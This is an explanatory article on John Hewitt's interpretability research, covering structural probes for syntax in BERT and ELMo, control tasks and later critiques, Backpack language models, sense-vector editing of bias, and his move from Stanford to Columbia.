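# John Hewitt's research on understanding language models: structural probes, Backpacks and the move to Columbia

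## Who is John Hewitt, and what does the research try to understand?

John Hewitt is an assistant professor of computer science at Columbia University in New York. He works in natural language processing, the study of programs that read and write human language, and he studies language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. His main papers are in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such programs. On his homepage in late 2026, Hewitt says he aims for the "safety, control, and efficacy" of language systems, through a deep understanding of their internal mechanisms and the often surprising ways they generalise.

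Hewitt studies what language models have learned and whether people can use that knowledge to correct them. In *Understanding Language Models through Discovery and by Design*, a talk at New York University, Hewitt (2024) compared language models with aeroplanes and microprocessors, which engineers understand well enough to fix when they break. The tools for fixing language models are coarse, which Hewitt attributed to how little people understand about how the models work. The talk offered two approaches to this problem. Researchers can look for structure in an existing model, as Hewitt did in 2019 with the structural probe, a method for finding grammar inside a network. Or they can design a model whose parts people can understand from the start, which was the idea behind the Backpack, an architecture from 2023. A researcher might show beyond doubt that a model has learned a rule of grammar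 and still have no way to change that rule, so the questions of what a model has learned and whether people can correct it need separate evidence.

### Words as lists of numbers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible string of words. It can do this one word at a time, by multiplying the probability of the first word by the probability of the second word given the first, and so on.

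$$P(w_1,\dots,w_k)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}p(w_i\mid w_{<i})$$

Here $w_{<i}$ stands for all the words before the $i$-th. A model that predicts the next word well has to learn a good deal about language and the world. In *Text Representation and Language Modeling*, the opening lecture of his Columbia course, Hewitt (2025) illustrates this with blanks for students to fill. Filling a blank before "fork" requires some grammar, and continuing 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 requires arithmetic. In another example, a film-goer says that all they got from two hours at the cinema was popcorn and a drink, and supplying their verdict on the film requires a sense of how people complain.

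A program must turn words into numbers before it can predict them. Language models use a representation of each word, a list of numbers called a vector, which they learn as they learn to predict. Spelling is a poor guide to meaning, since "worse" shares more letters with "wise" than "smart" does. Numbering the vocabulary from 0 upwards doesn't capture meaning either, because the numbers show only whether two words are the same.

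The lecture builds a toy version that starts from random vectors. To predict the next word, the toy model averages the vectors of the words so far into a single vector $h$, then compares $h$ with the vector $v_w$ of every word $w$ in the vocabulary $V$:

$$P(w_i \mid w_{<i}) = \frac{\exp(v_{w_i}^\top h)}{\sum_{w \in V}\exp(v_w^\top h)}$$

The better a word's vector matches the average, the higher its probability. Each training step uses a real text and moves the vector of the word that came next slightly in the direction of $h$. In the simplest case, where that word has not already occurred in the text, the step is proportional to $(1-P)\,h$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave the word. If $P$ was 0.1, the factor in front of $h$ is 0.9, but if $P$ was 0.95, the factor is only 0.05 and the vector hardly moves.

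Hewitt trained a model of this form, with 100 numbers per vector, on roughly a billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of text related to the Linux operating system. Without any labels showing which words were related, the model placed "tables" and "MySQL" among the nearest neighbours of "database", and "Git" and "clone" among those of "repository".

Hewitt points out that the toy model's average ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" come out the same. The model also gives each word one fixed vector, as did word2vec and GloVe, two sets of word vectors that researchers used widely in the years before 2018. With fixed vectors, "bank" has the same representation whether it means a riverbank or a bank on a city street. A context-dependent representation comes from a function that takes in the whole text and returns a vector for each word in it, so the two uses of "bank"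 can receive different vectors.

ELMo and BERT, both from 2018, produce representations of this second kind. ELMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, processes a sentence word by word in both directions. BERT, from Google, is a Transformer, the standard architecture of current language models. A Transformer processes a text in a stack of layers. In each layer, every word's vector takes in a weighted mixture of information from other words' vectors, and the network computes these weights anew for each text. BERT's developers trained it to predict words hidden within sentences, so it is a language model only in a loose sense. Hewitt's first findings about grammar concern these two systems, which are tiny compared with the models of 2026.

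Developers can also train a finished model further on a small set of examples, a step known as finetuning. This often improves results on the task, but the improvement is weak evidence about what the model has learned. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about his 2019 work, Hewitt objected that a better score after finetuning does not test any specific hypothesis about the information inside the model, and that it is seldom clear what knowledge a set of test questions requires.

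### The chef and the store

Grammar allows a sharper test. The same blog post works through the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food." A reader understands that the chef is the one without food. But the last six words, "the store was out of food", also form a sentence, with the wrong meaning, so a program that relied on neighbouring words would misread the original.

A dependency tree records the right reading. It is a diagram of the sentence's grammar that links each word to the word it depends on. "Chef" attaches to "was" as its subject. "Ran" attaches to "chef", because the running tells the reader which chef, then "to" attaches to "ran" and "store" to "to". The path from "was" to "store" therefore runs was, chef, ran, to, store, which makes four links, while "chef" is a single link away. Distance in the tree is almost the reverse of distance along the line of text:

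| Word | Places before "was" in the text | Links from "was" in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| chef | 6 | 1 |
| ran | 4 | 2 |
| to | 3 | 3 |
| store | 1 | 4 |

A model that only predicts words could still benefit from something like this tree. Suppose the sentence opens a story. A continuation in which the chef stocks up and returns to the restaurant is much more likely than one in which the chef finds no food and has to try another store. Connecting "was" with "chef" helps the model give the first continuation the higher probability. Training on prediction therefore rewards a grasp of grammar, even though nobody shows the model a tree and the vectors it works with have no explicit place for one. Whether ELMo and BERT learned something tree-like is an empirical question, and Hewitt's post distinguishes two ways of investigating it.

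Some studies of language models test their behaviour. In 2016 Tal Linzen, who later hosted Hewitt's New York talk, and his colleagues tested whether language models prefer the verb form that agrees with the true subject when another noun comes between subject and verb. Researchers can run such a test without a theory of how the model gets its answer, so the result doesn't explain the mechanism. Other studies use a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict a property, such as part of speech, from the larger model's representations. A successful probe is more useful because researchers can also use it to extract the information.

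However, Hewitt wrote in the post that a probe shows only whether a model encodes something in a form that particular probe can extract, not whether the model has learned it. A probe may also learn the task from its own training examples and rely little on the model's representations, a concern Hewitt and Percy Liang addressed later in 2019 with their control tasks.

### From Penn to Columbia

Hewitt studied computer and information science at the University of Pennsylvania from 2014 to 2018. His early papers were mostly about machine translation. The first, written with Matt Post and David Yarowsky of Johns Hopkins University, dealt with languages for which little text exists. At Stanford, he turned to what networks learn about grammar. According to a CV he kept as a doctoral student, he began research there in September 2018, with Christopher Manning and Liang as his advisers and a fellowship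 from the US National Science Foundation.

ELMo and BERT came out that year. Hewitt published the structural probe with Manning in June 2019 and the control-task paper with Liang that November. He lists no prize for the structural probe, but the control-task paper, which questioned what probes show, was runner-up for best paper at EMNLP, one of the main conferences in natural language processing. In 2023 the Backpack paper, which Hewitt wrote with John Thickstun and both advisers, won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. An early version of the work on model editing received an honourable mention at a workshop that year.

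During his PhD he also interned at Google AI and, from June to October 2022, at DeepMind, and was head teaching assistant and co-instructor for Stanford's natural language processing course. "Lost in the Middle" (2023) is probably the best known of his other co-authored papers. It found that language models often make poor use of information in the middle of a long input.

In February and March 2024, Hewitt gave the talk on discovery and design at Columbia, New York University and Harvard, then at Northwestern and Michigan. A series of talks like this near the end of a PhD usually means job interviews, and Columbia did hire him. He had already spoken about Backpacks to Columbia's language researchers in July 2023.

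The date of Hewitt's appointment is unclear. Columbia University's *CS Welcomes Six New Faculty* announced him and five other recruits, but it is undated. Its web address includes the year 2025, but its text still lists one of the six, the robotics researcher Yunzhu Li, at the University of Illinois. Li joined Columbia in July 2024, according to Elliott (2024) in *Welcoming Our New Faculty for 2024*. The announcement therefore most likely appeared between February and July 2024, though its entry for Li may have been out of date.

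Hewitt's job at Columbia began between late September 2024 and September 2025, most likely in the summer of 2025. Elliott's list of the sixteen people who joined Columbia's engineering school in 2024, which the school published that September, does not include him. Columbia University's *Fall 2025 Computer Science W4705 section 002* (2025) lists him as the instructor of a lecture course on natural language processing with 157 students, and his notes for the first lecture are dated July 2025. Hewitt also describes himself as a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, but does not say when that role began.

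Hewitt's group was still small and had no proper name in late 2026. Columbia University's *John's As-Yet Unnamed Lab* lists one PhD student who started in 2025, six undergraduate and master's students, and one visitor. One of the master's students has an end date of 2026, but the other five students at those levels are still more than the two to four Hewitt hopes to work with at a time.

The lab's stated purpose matches the one on Hewitt's homepage, but the emphasis has changed since he was hired. In its announcement, Columbia University gave his long-term goals as designing systems that learn many of the world's languages and that provide interfaces for controlling and understanding their behaviour. The later descriptions still include control and understanding, but they add safety and no longer mention the many languages. His teaching covers a similar range of topics. The schedule in Columbia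 University's *COMS 4705* (2026) includes lectures on Transformers and finetuning, one on AI safety, and one on interpretability, which the lab's PhD student is due to give on 7 December.

Hewitt plans to admit roughly four new PhD students for autumn 2027 to work on interpretability, safety, reasoning and generalisation. That would take the lab from one doctoral student to about five.

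## Can a probe show that a language model has learned grammar?

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) use a structural probe to test whether distances between ELMo's or BERT's word vectors follow the same pattern as distances between words in a dependency tree. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links between them, such as the four between "was" and "store" in the sentence about the chef. These distances are enough to redraw the tree, because any two words at distance 1 share a link.

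### Measuring trees with distances

The raw distance between two vectors is unlikely to match the tree, because the vectors hold many kinds of information besides grammar. Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis was that a single matrix $B$ could pick out the part that encodes grammar. For two words with vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$, the squared distance after this transformation is

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2=(B(h_i-h_j))^\top(B(h_i-h_j))$$

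and it should equal the number of links between the two words. The same $B$ has to work for every sentence.

Hewitt and Manning trained $B$ on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with grammatical annotations, and left the language model itself unchanged. Training looks for the matrix with the smallest total error:

$$\min_B\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|d_{T_\ell}(w_i,w_j)-d_B(h_i,h_j)^2\right|$$

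Here $d_{T_\ell}$ is the true distance in the tree of sentence $\ell$, and $|s_\ell|$ is the sentence's length. Dividing by the squared length keeps long sentences from dominating, since they contain many more pairs of words.

For a new sentence, the probe predicts a distance for every pair of words. A standard algorithm then connects all the words into a minimum spanning tree, the set of links without loops that has the smallest total distance. Researchers can compare this tree with the correct one link by link. To find the direction of the links, Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe, which matches the squared length of each transformed vector to the word's depth, the number of links between it and the top of the tree. The deeper of two linked words depends on the other.

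Without the squaring, distances between points cannot match even a very small tree. Suppose one word has links to three others. Each of the three is 1 link from the central word and 2 links from the other two. Two points that are 1 unit from a centre and 2 units apart must lie on opposite sides of it, and no third point can be opposite both. Now put the central word at the origin and the others at $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The squared distance from the centre to each word is 1, and the squared distance between any two of the outer words is $1+1=2$, as in the tree. Giving every link its own perpendicular direction works for a tree of any shape. Hewitt and Manning had found by experiment that squaring worked better, but left open the question of why.

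The probe recovered far more of the tree from trained models than from the baselines:

| What the tree comes from | Links recovered (%) | Top word found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain linking each word to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| Untrained network on those vectors | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

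The untrained network is the most informative baseline. It mixes information between words much as ELMo does, but its weights are random, so nothing the probe finds there was learned from context. The trees the probe produced from it were mostly chains with a few simple departures. ELMo scored 17 points higher than this baseline and BERT-large 23 points higher, which is good evidence that training on prediction adds information about grammar.

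This information also needs few dimensions. ELMo and BERT-large represent each word with 1,024 numbers, but allowing the transformed vectors more than 64 or 128 dimensions did not improve the probe's results further.

### Could the probe have learned the task itself?

A powerful enough probe could learn a good deal by itself from almost 40,000 Penn Treebank training sentences. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this risk by giving probes a second task that has nothing to do with language.

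In part-of-speech tagging, a probe receives a word's vector and chooses one of 45 tags, such as singular noun. For the matching control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word type a random tag, with common tags more likely, and used it for every occurrence of the word. "Dog" might be tagged as a preposition everywhere it appears. ELMo cannot have learned these arbitrary labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

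| Probe on ELMo's first contextual layer | Part of speech (%) | Control (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

On the real task, the linear probe and the small neural network with one hidden layer were almost equally accurate. The network was much better at memorising nonsense, so its score on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden units from 1,000 to 10 lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes, but it did not reliably help.

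Hewitt and Liang also built a control task for grammatical links, in which each word type is arbitrarily assigned to attach always to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A simple bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words, reached 89.0% on the real links and 82.4% on the control. A network with one hidden layer reached 92.3% on the real links and 93.0% on the control. Hewitt and Liang did not test the structural probe this way.

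A probe with low selectivity could have memorised its answers, but low selectivity doesn't prove that it did. Hewitt and Liang found some further evidence in the probes' mistakes. The network probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, while the linear probe made this error much less often. They suspected that the network probe was picking up signs of a plural and of a name separately and combining them itself.

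Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. Earlier studies had found part of speech easier to predict from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second, and the linear probe was also more accurate on the first, at 97.2% against 96.6%. But its selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. The first layer is closer to the input, so a probe may more easily identify the word there and look up its usual tag. With the one-hidden-layer network, accuracy was 97.0% on the second layer and 97.1% on the untrained network, but selectivity was 8.8 on the second layer and only 1.6 on the untrained network. The difference in selectivity suggests that the second layer had learned something about parts of speech, which accuracy alone would not show. Hewitt and Liang left open which of ELMo's layers represents parts of speech better.

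### Three objections from Cambridge

Rowan Hall Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell, both then at Cambridge, co-wrote three papers that challenged this work. The first, *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020), questioned why a probe should need a special design. It kept the structural probe's matrix and distance function but trained them with an ordinary method for parsers, programs that work out the grammar of sentences. On multilingual BERT, the parser recovered more grammatical links than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, and led by 11.1 points in English. The structural probe did better in all nine languages when they were compared on how well the order of the predicted distances between all pairs of words matched the order of the true distances.

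The difference arises because the parser only needs to place linked words near each other and the rest farther away, while the structural probe must get every distance right. Hewitt and Manning had acknowledged that a more complex probe would find more links, and said they were testing a stricter claim about the whole space. The parser's success doesn't refute that claim, but it means that 82.5% doesn't measure how much grammar BERT contains, since a different training method might find more in the same vectors.

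The second objection was that the probes may rely on meaning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), replaced words in test sentences with invented ones of the same grammatical type. "I enjoyed your presentations very much" became "I povicated your briticists very much". This kept the tree the same but removed most clues from meaning. With the parser method, the share of links recovered from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa fell by 15.4 points on average. With the structural probe, BERT's lead over a simple baseline on distance correlation fell by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and GPT-2 did slightly worse than a plain chain of words.

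Part of what looked like grammar was therefore probably meaning, but not all of it, since BERT still beat a context-free baseline by 20.4 points with the parser method. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell also warned that the probes might be at fault because they had been trained only on normal sentences. They added that the trees are a simplified version of grammar. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees if the links have no direction or label, but over a billion if they have both.

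The third objection challenged the idea of selectivity. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) defined probing as estimating mutual information, meaning how much a vector reduces uncertainty about, say, a word's part of speech. On this definition, the most accurate probe always gives the best estimate, however complex it is, and a probe learning a task is no different from a representation encoding it. But the definition also implies that searching BERT's vectors for grammar would be pointless, because BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different vectors, which therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves.

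Pimentel and colleagues also objected to how control tasks work. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. They asked why a good probe should be bad at memorising when learning a language involves so much of it. They also tested eleven languages and found that BERT provided more information about parts of speech than fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, in only five. BERT provided more information about the type of grammatical link in all eleven, but by at most about 12%.

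Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang using the same mathematics. They split a probe's average error into three parts:

$$\text{error}=H(T)-I(T;R)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the correct labels before anyone looks at the vectors, and $I(T;R)$ is the information the vectors provide about them. The last term measures how far the probe's predictions $q$ are from the best possible ones, $p$. The error can be low because the vectors are informative or because the probe has learned the task well, the distinction Hewitt and Liang drew. Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that selectivity and the alternative proposed by Pimentel and colleagues are almost equivalent. Their experiments support this only weakly, since the rank correlation between the two measures across more than 10,000 probe settings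 was between 0.09 and 0.16, depending on the language. They counted this as close agreement because switching between accuracy and average error gave correlations just as low.

### Counting only usable information

In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues replied that mutual information is the wrong thing to measure. An encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the plain text, but a reader without the key can't use it. Similarly, BERT may help by making grammar easier to extract, even though it adds no information to the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues had themselves called for future work to define ease of extraction more rigorously.

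Hewitt and colleagues adopted a measure called V-information, which counts only what a chosen family of probes, $\mathcal V$, can extract from a representation $R$ about a property $Y$:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R)$$

$H_{\mathcal V}$ is the uncertainty that remains when the best probe in the family makes the predictions. Choosing a simple probe then becomes part of the hypothesis rather than an arbitrary restriction.

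Their paper also changed how researchers can compare a representation with a baseline. The usual method trains one probe on each and subtracts the scores. This can mislead. Imagine a representation that encodes parts of speech only where the word itself leaves them in doubt. It would score below a list of words with their usual tags, because few words are ambiguous, although it contains exactly what the list lacks. Conditional probing therefore gives the baseline $b$ to both probes and the representation $r$ to only one:

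$$\text{Perf}([b;r])-\text{Perf}([b;0])$$

The result is what the representation adds to the baseline.

Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to revisit the question about ELMo's layers, with the context-free word vectors as the baseline. Under the usual comparison, the first contextual layer provided 0.20 bits of usable information about parts of speech beyond the baseline, and the second provided 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer stayed ahead, but the gap halved, so Hewitt and Liang's suspicion about word identity was at least partly right. In RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, information about parts of speech had seemed to fade in the deeper layers, but only the part already present in the input faded, and what the network had added from context persisted. For names and sentence sentiment, the new method did not change the pattern across layers.

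### Does the model use the tree?

Conditional probing better describes what a probe can read out, but it cannot show that the language model uses that information. Probing has still become a large field, and *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on grammar in language models, analysed 147 studies that used it. Since 2025, researchers have looked more closely at what structural probes detect and whether it is connected to what models do.

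The probes partly detect that two words are close together. In his 2019 blog post, Hewitt showed a few sentences in which the probe on BERT-large kept a verb close to its subject despite several nouns in between, although other parts of the trees were wrong. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues ran a much larger test on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, using 80,000 generated sentences. A single noun in between often misled an extended version of the probe. In sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are big", it tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". The problem was milder in BERT-large, which may help explain Hewitt's more encouraging examples. Separating a subject from its verb by three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points, but the probes still did far better than a baseline based on word distance.

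Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the training data may be part of the cause, because most links in ordinary text join neighbouring words. The models may also encode grammar in a way no linear probe can capture, or fail to encode it fully.

Structural probes recover some grammatical relations much more easily than others. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) scored 42 relations separately. The probes did well on set phrases and passive auxiliaries, but poorly on links between clauses, such as the one from "burned" to "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". On BERT, the length and spread of the distances between linked words and the variety of words that can head a relation accounted for about 74% of the differences between relations. The pattern was similar in four other models.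 An abstract rule of grammar should apply equally well to familiar and varied vocabulary, so the effect of variety suggests that the encoding is less abstract than a linguist's tree. Vigneaux and colleagues also say that nobody has yet proved that models use the encoding the probes detect.

If models did rely on it, one might expect those with clearer trees to make better grammatical choices. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this, with Manning, Hewitt's co-author on the structural probe, among the researchers. They compared probe scores with behaviour in 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, small by the standards of late 2026. The behavioural test used 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and a model passed a pair if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The structural probe's score explained only about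 5% of the differences in overall accuracy between models, and the relationship was not statistically significant.

Agarwal and colleagues then looked at the link on which a choice should depend, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of four difficult sets, the probe's success in finding that link matched the model's success on the pair only 40–60% of the time for most models. This is a serious problem for using a probe score as a measure of grammatical ability. It is weaker evidence that the models ignore trees, because the study did not change anything inside them and a model might use the information in a form the probes miss.

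To show that a model uses a representation, researchers must change the representation and see what happens. Agarwal and colleagues cite 2021 experiments by Mycal Tucker and others in which altering information found by a probe changed a model's behaviour in predictable ways, but not consistently across models or probes. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) proposes a more direct test of attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that control which words exchange information. Some heads reliably connect verbs with their subjects. If the model depends on these heads, forcing them to attend to another noun should make it continue the sentence as though that noun were the subject. The test also interferes with other heads in the same way for comparison.

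*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) combines structural probing with activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. Across 13 models, the effects varied from layer to layer, and in one comparison of two grammatical contrasts, no model showed both most strongly in the same layer. The paper calls it "opportunistic" to report only the best layer and cites Hewitt and Manning's 2019 paper as an example, although that paper also plotted results for every layer. Patching had its main effect near the layer where the probe's signal was strongest. But that effect was a change in the distances the probe measures, so it shows how the geometry arises rather than whether the model's choice of words depends on it.

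Some of the most direct evidence comes from GPT-OSS, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports interventions designed to separate the effects of sentence structure from those of word order. Each intervention should work in both of two conditions if only order matters, but in just one if structure matters. In five of eight sets of results, the score in the condition where the intervention should fail was at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other three it was 0.38, 0.53 and 0.61, so word order still had some influence.

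## Can a language model be built so that it is easier to understand and correct?

The effects of an intervention inside a Transformer are hard to predict because the model's vectors depend on the whole text, so the same change can act differently in different sentences. *Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) introduced an architecture designed to avoid this problem. In one of the paper's examples, a language model tends to favour "he" after "The CEO believes that". The bias seems to come from the word "CEO", because replacing it with "nurse" reverses the preference. Ideally, a researcher could change something about "CEO" once and correct the bias wherever the word appears.

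### How a Backpack makes a prediction

A Backpack has 16 fixed vectors, its sense vectors, for each word in the vocabulary. To predict what follows "The CEO believes that", it collects the sense vectors of these four words, 64 in all. They are the same 64 vectors in any text that contains the four words. A Transformer then processes the whole opening, but only to compute a weight for each of the 64 vectors. No weight can be negative, and for each of the 16 senses the weights across the words add up to 1. The Backpack multiplies every sense vector by its weight and adds up the results:

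$$o_i=\sum_{j=1}^{i}\sum_{\ell=1}^{16}\alpha_{\ell ij}\,C(x_j)_\ell$$

Here $C(x_j)_\ell$ is sense vector $\ell$ of the $j$-th word, and $\alpha_{\ell ij}$ is its weight when the model has read $i$ words. The Backpack turns $o_i$ into word scores and probabilities in the same way as the toy model from Hewitt's lecture. A Backpack with one sense vector per word and equal weights is an averaging model of the same kind. Researchers call such an average a bag of words, and the name "Backpack" refers to a more orderly bag.

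Each sense vector therefore contributes a fixed list of word scores, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$ that depends on the context. If $E$ is the matrix of vocabulary vectors and a researcher adds $\Delta$ to a sense vector, the scores change by $\alpha E^\top\Delta$ in every text. The weights stay the same, because the Transformer computes them without using the sense vectors. Suppose an edit lowers the score of "he" relative to "she" by 2. Where the sense has a weight of 0.5, the odds of "he" against "she" fall by a factor of about 2.7. Where its weight is 0.1, they fall by a factor of about 1.2, and they do not rise in any context.

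Researchers can read a sense vector by listing the words it scores highest. For "science", sense 3 gives high scores to "fiction" and "denial", sense 10 to "settled", and sense 8 to "experiments" and "rats". The senses reflect different ways in which the word helps to predict other words, rather than dictionary meanings. The same sense number often has a similar role across the vocabulary. Sense 3 tends to predict the next piece of text, such as "cutter" after "pizza" or "rate" after "interest", while sense 14 of "build" gives high scores to things people build, such as "bridges". This may be because one small network generates all the sense vectors from the words' ordinary vectors. The lists show only part of each sense vector, which gives a score to all 50,257 words and word pieces.

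### What the structure cost

Hewitt and colleagues trained Backpacks of three sizes on a large collection of web text. They compared each one with a Transformer the same size as the one that computes the Backpack's weights. The table gives sizes in millions of parameters, the numbers set during training. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from distant context, and BLiMP tests whether it assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones.

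| Backpack / Transformer size | Perplexity | LAMBADA (%) | BLiMP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40M / 30M | 31.5 / 34.4 | 24.7 / 21.3 | 75.6 / 77.8 |
| 100M / 70M | 23.5 / 24.5 | 31.6 / 29.7 | 76.2 / 80.4 |
| 170M / 124M | 20.1 / 20.2 | 37.5 / 34.9 | 76.3 / 81.9 |

The largest Backpack needed 170 million parameters to match a Transformer with 124 million, and took about 1.4 times as long to run. It was better at using distant context but worse at grammar. As the models grew, the Backpack's lead in perplexity shrank from 2.9 to 0.1 and its deficit in grammar widened from 2.2 points to 5.6, though three pairs of small models are weak evidence for a trend.

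Hewitt and his co-authors wrote that they did not know whether Backpacks are as expressive as Transformers. People had often objected that a sum of fixed vectors could not handle negation. Hewitt's team replied that the Transformer can recognise a "not" and shift the weights, as long as the text so far supplies the right vectors. They also argued that a sufficiently complex network could combine sense vectors freely if there were enough independent ones. The ban on negative weights weakens this argument, because it stops the model from subtracting one vector from another. More sense vectors did improve the model in shorter training runs, where perplexity fell from 38.6 with one per word to 29.3 with four, 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64.

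Hewitt and his coauthors conceded that Backpacks look less efficient than Transformers. However, a trained Backpack can look up its sense vectors instead of recomputing them, and it needs only the vectors for the words in the text it is processing.

### Turning down a sense

Sense 10 of many job words carries a gender stereotype. For "nurse", it raises the score of "She" and lowers the score of "himself". Hewitt and colleagues tested 40 job words in prompts such as "My CEO said that". For each prompt, they divided the probability of the more likely pronoun, "he" or "she", by the probability of the other. They then averaged these ratios, so an unbiased model would score 1.

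The unedited Backpack scored 4.34. Removing sense 10 from the job words lowered the score to 2.88, and tuning how much was removed for each profession, using separate prompts, lowered it to 2.16. The reported 65% reduction for the second result refers to the excess over 1, $(4.34-2.16)/(4.34-1)\approx 0.65$. The ratio itself fell by half. A comparable edit to the Transformer removed a "gender direction" from the job word's vector but only lowered its score from 7.02 to 6.72. The Backpack was less biased even before the edit, and the researchers had no strong explanation for that.

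Hewitt and his co-authors also steered text towards a topic by raising the weights of related senses. At the strongest setting, a classifier placed 35% of the texts on the intended topic, up from 7%. An older and slower method for Transformers reached 38%, but its output was much less like ordinary web text, scoring 0.41 against 0.83 on a scale where higher means more similar. In another experiment, they changed the model's associations for "MacBook" from Apple to HP, and the model then wrote about HP's computing strategy. They showed only a few samples.

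These methods depend on words having meanings of their own, which is less true of single characters in Chinese. In *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, Sun and Hewitt (2023) trained a Backpack with 134 million parameters that processes text one character at a time. Its perplexity was 9.18, worse than the 8.87 of a Transformer with 104 million. A smaller Backpack did better than its Transformer, 16.25 against 16.66, so here too the advantage disappeared with size. Training was also less stable, because poor batches of text could cause sudden large changes in the sense vectors.

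Edits to characters did affect whole words. The word for "beach" combines characters for "sand" and "beach". Quadrupling the influence of "sand" made the character for "castle" 1.42 times as likely to follow and "sea" 0.62 times as likely. The word for "soldier" ends in a character meaning "arms". Removing sense 15 from that character cut the pronoun ratio from 58 to 21. But removing it from both characters of a word worked less well, and the researchers found no single sense that carried gender bias in every word. They also had no effective way to edit loanwords whose characters represent only sounds.

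### Learning from one example

In the 2023 experiments, researchers chose the sense vectors by hand. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, automated the choice and set a harder test for corrections. A canonical example is one simple statement of wanted or unwanted behaviour, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis". From this statement alone, the model should learn to give the capital in more complex text, such as a paragraph about the country. Six datasets applied this idea to facts, bias and grammar:

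| Dataset | Canonical example | What counts as success in harder text |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Romania's capital is Bucuresti | At least 20% probability for the capital |
| Company heads | Renault's CEO is Luca de Meo | At least 5% for the name |
| Stereotypes | Researchers are coldhearted (unwanted) | At most 0.1% for the stereotyped word |
| Gender | "The nurse said", then "she" or "he" | Neither pronoun over 1.5 times as likely as the other |
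| New entities | A paragraph about the singer Phoebe Bridgers | At least 5% for a name from her Wikipedia entry |
| Difficult grammar | "The pilots screen", not "screens" | The right verb form at least 16 times as likely |

The edited model also had to remain almost unchanged on ordinary text. If $L$ is a model's average prediction error, or loss, on such text, the rule was

$$\frac{L_{\text{edited}}}{L_{\text{original}}}\le 1+\epsilon$$

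with $\epsilon$ set to 0.001, 0.0001 or 0.00001. Under the strictest limit, a loss of 3 could rise to no more than 3.00003.

The new method, sense finetuning, first looks for sense vectors that matter more to the example than to text in general. It adds up the weights each sense vector $c$ receives when the model predicts the words in question, then subtracts a multiple of the weight it usually receives in ordinary text $R$:

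$$\text{importance}(c)=\sum_t\alpha_{tc}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_R\Big[\sum_t\alpha_{tc}\Big]$$

For each example, the method picks about ten of the roughly 800,000 sense vectors and trains only those. To make a word more likely, training moves the chosen vectors towards that word's vector and away from the average of what the model had predicted. For the example "The capital of Nauru is Yaren", the method picked sense vectors of "aur", a piece of the word "Nauru", and training raised the scores they give to the two pieces of "Yaren".

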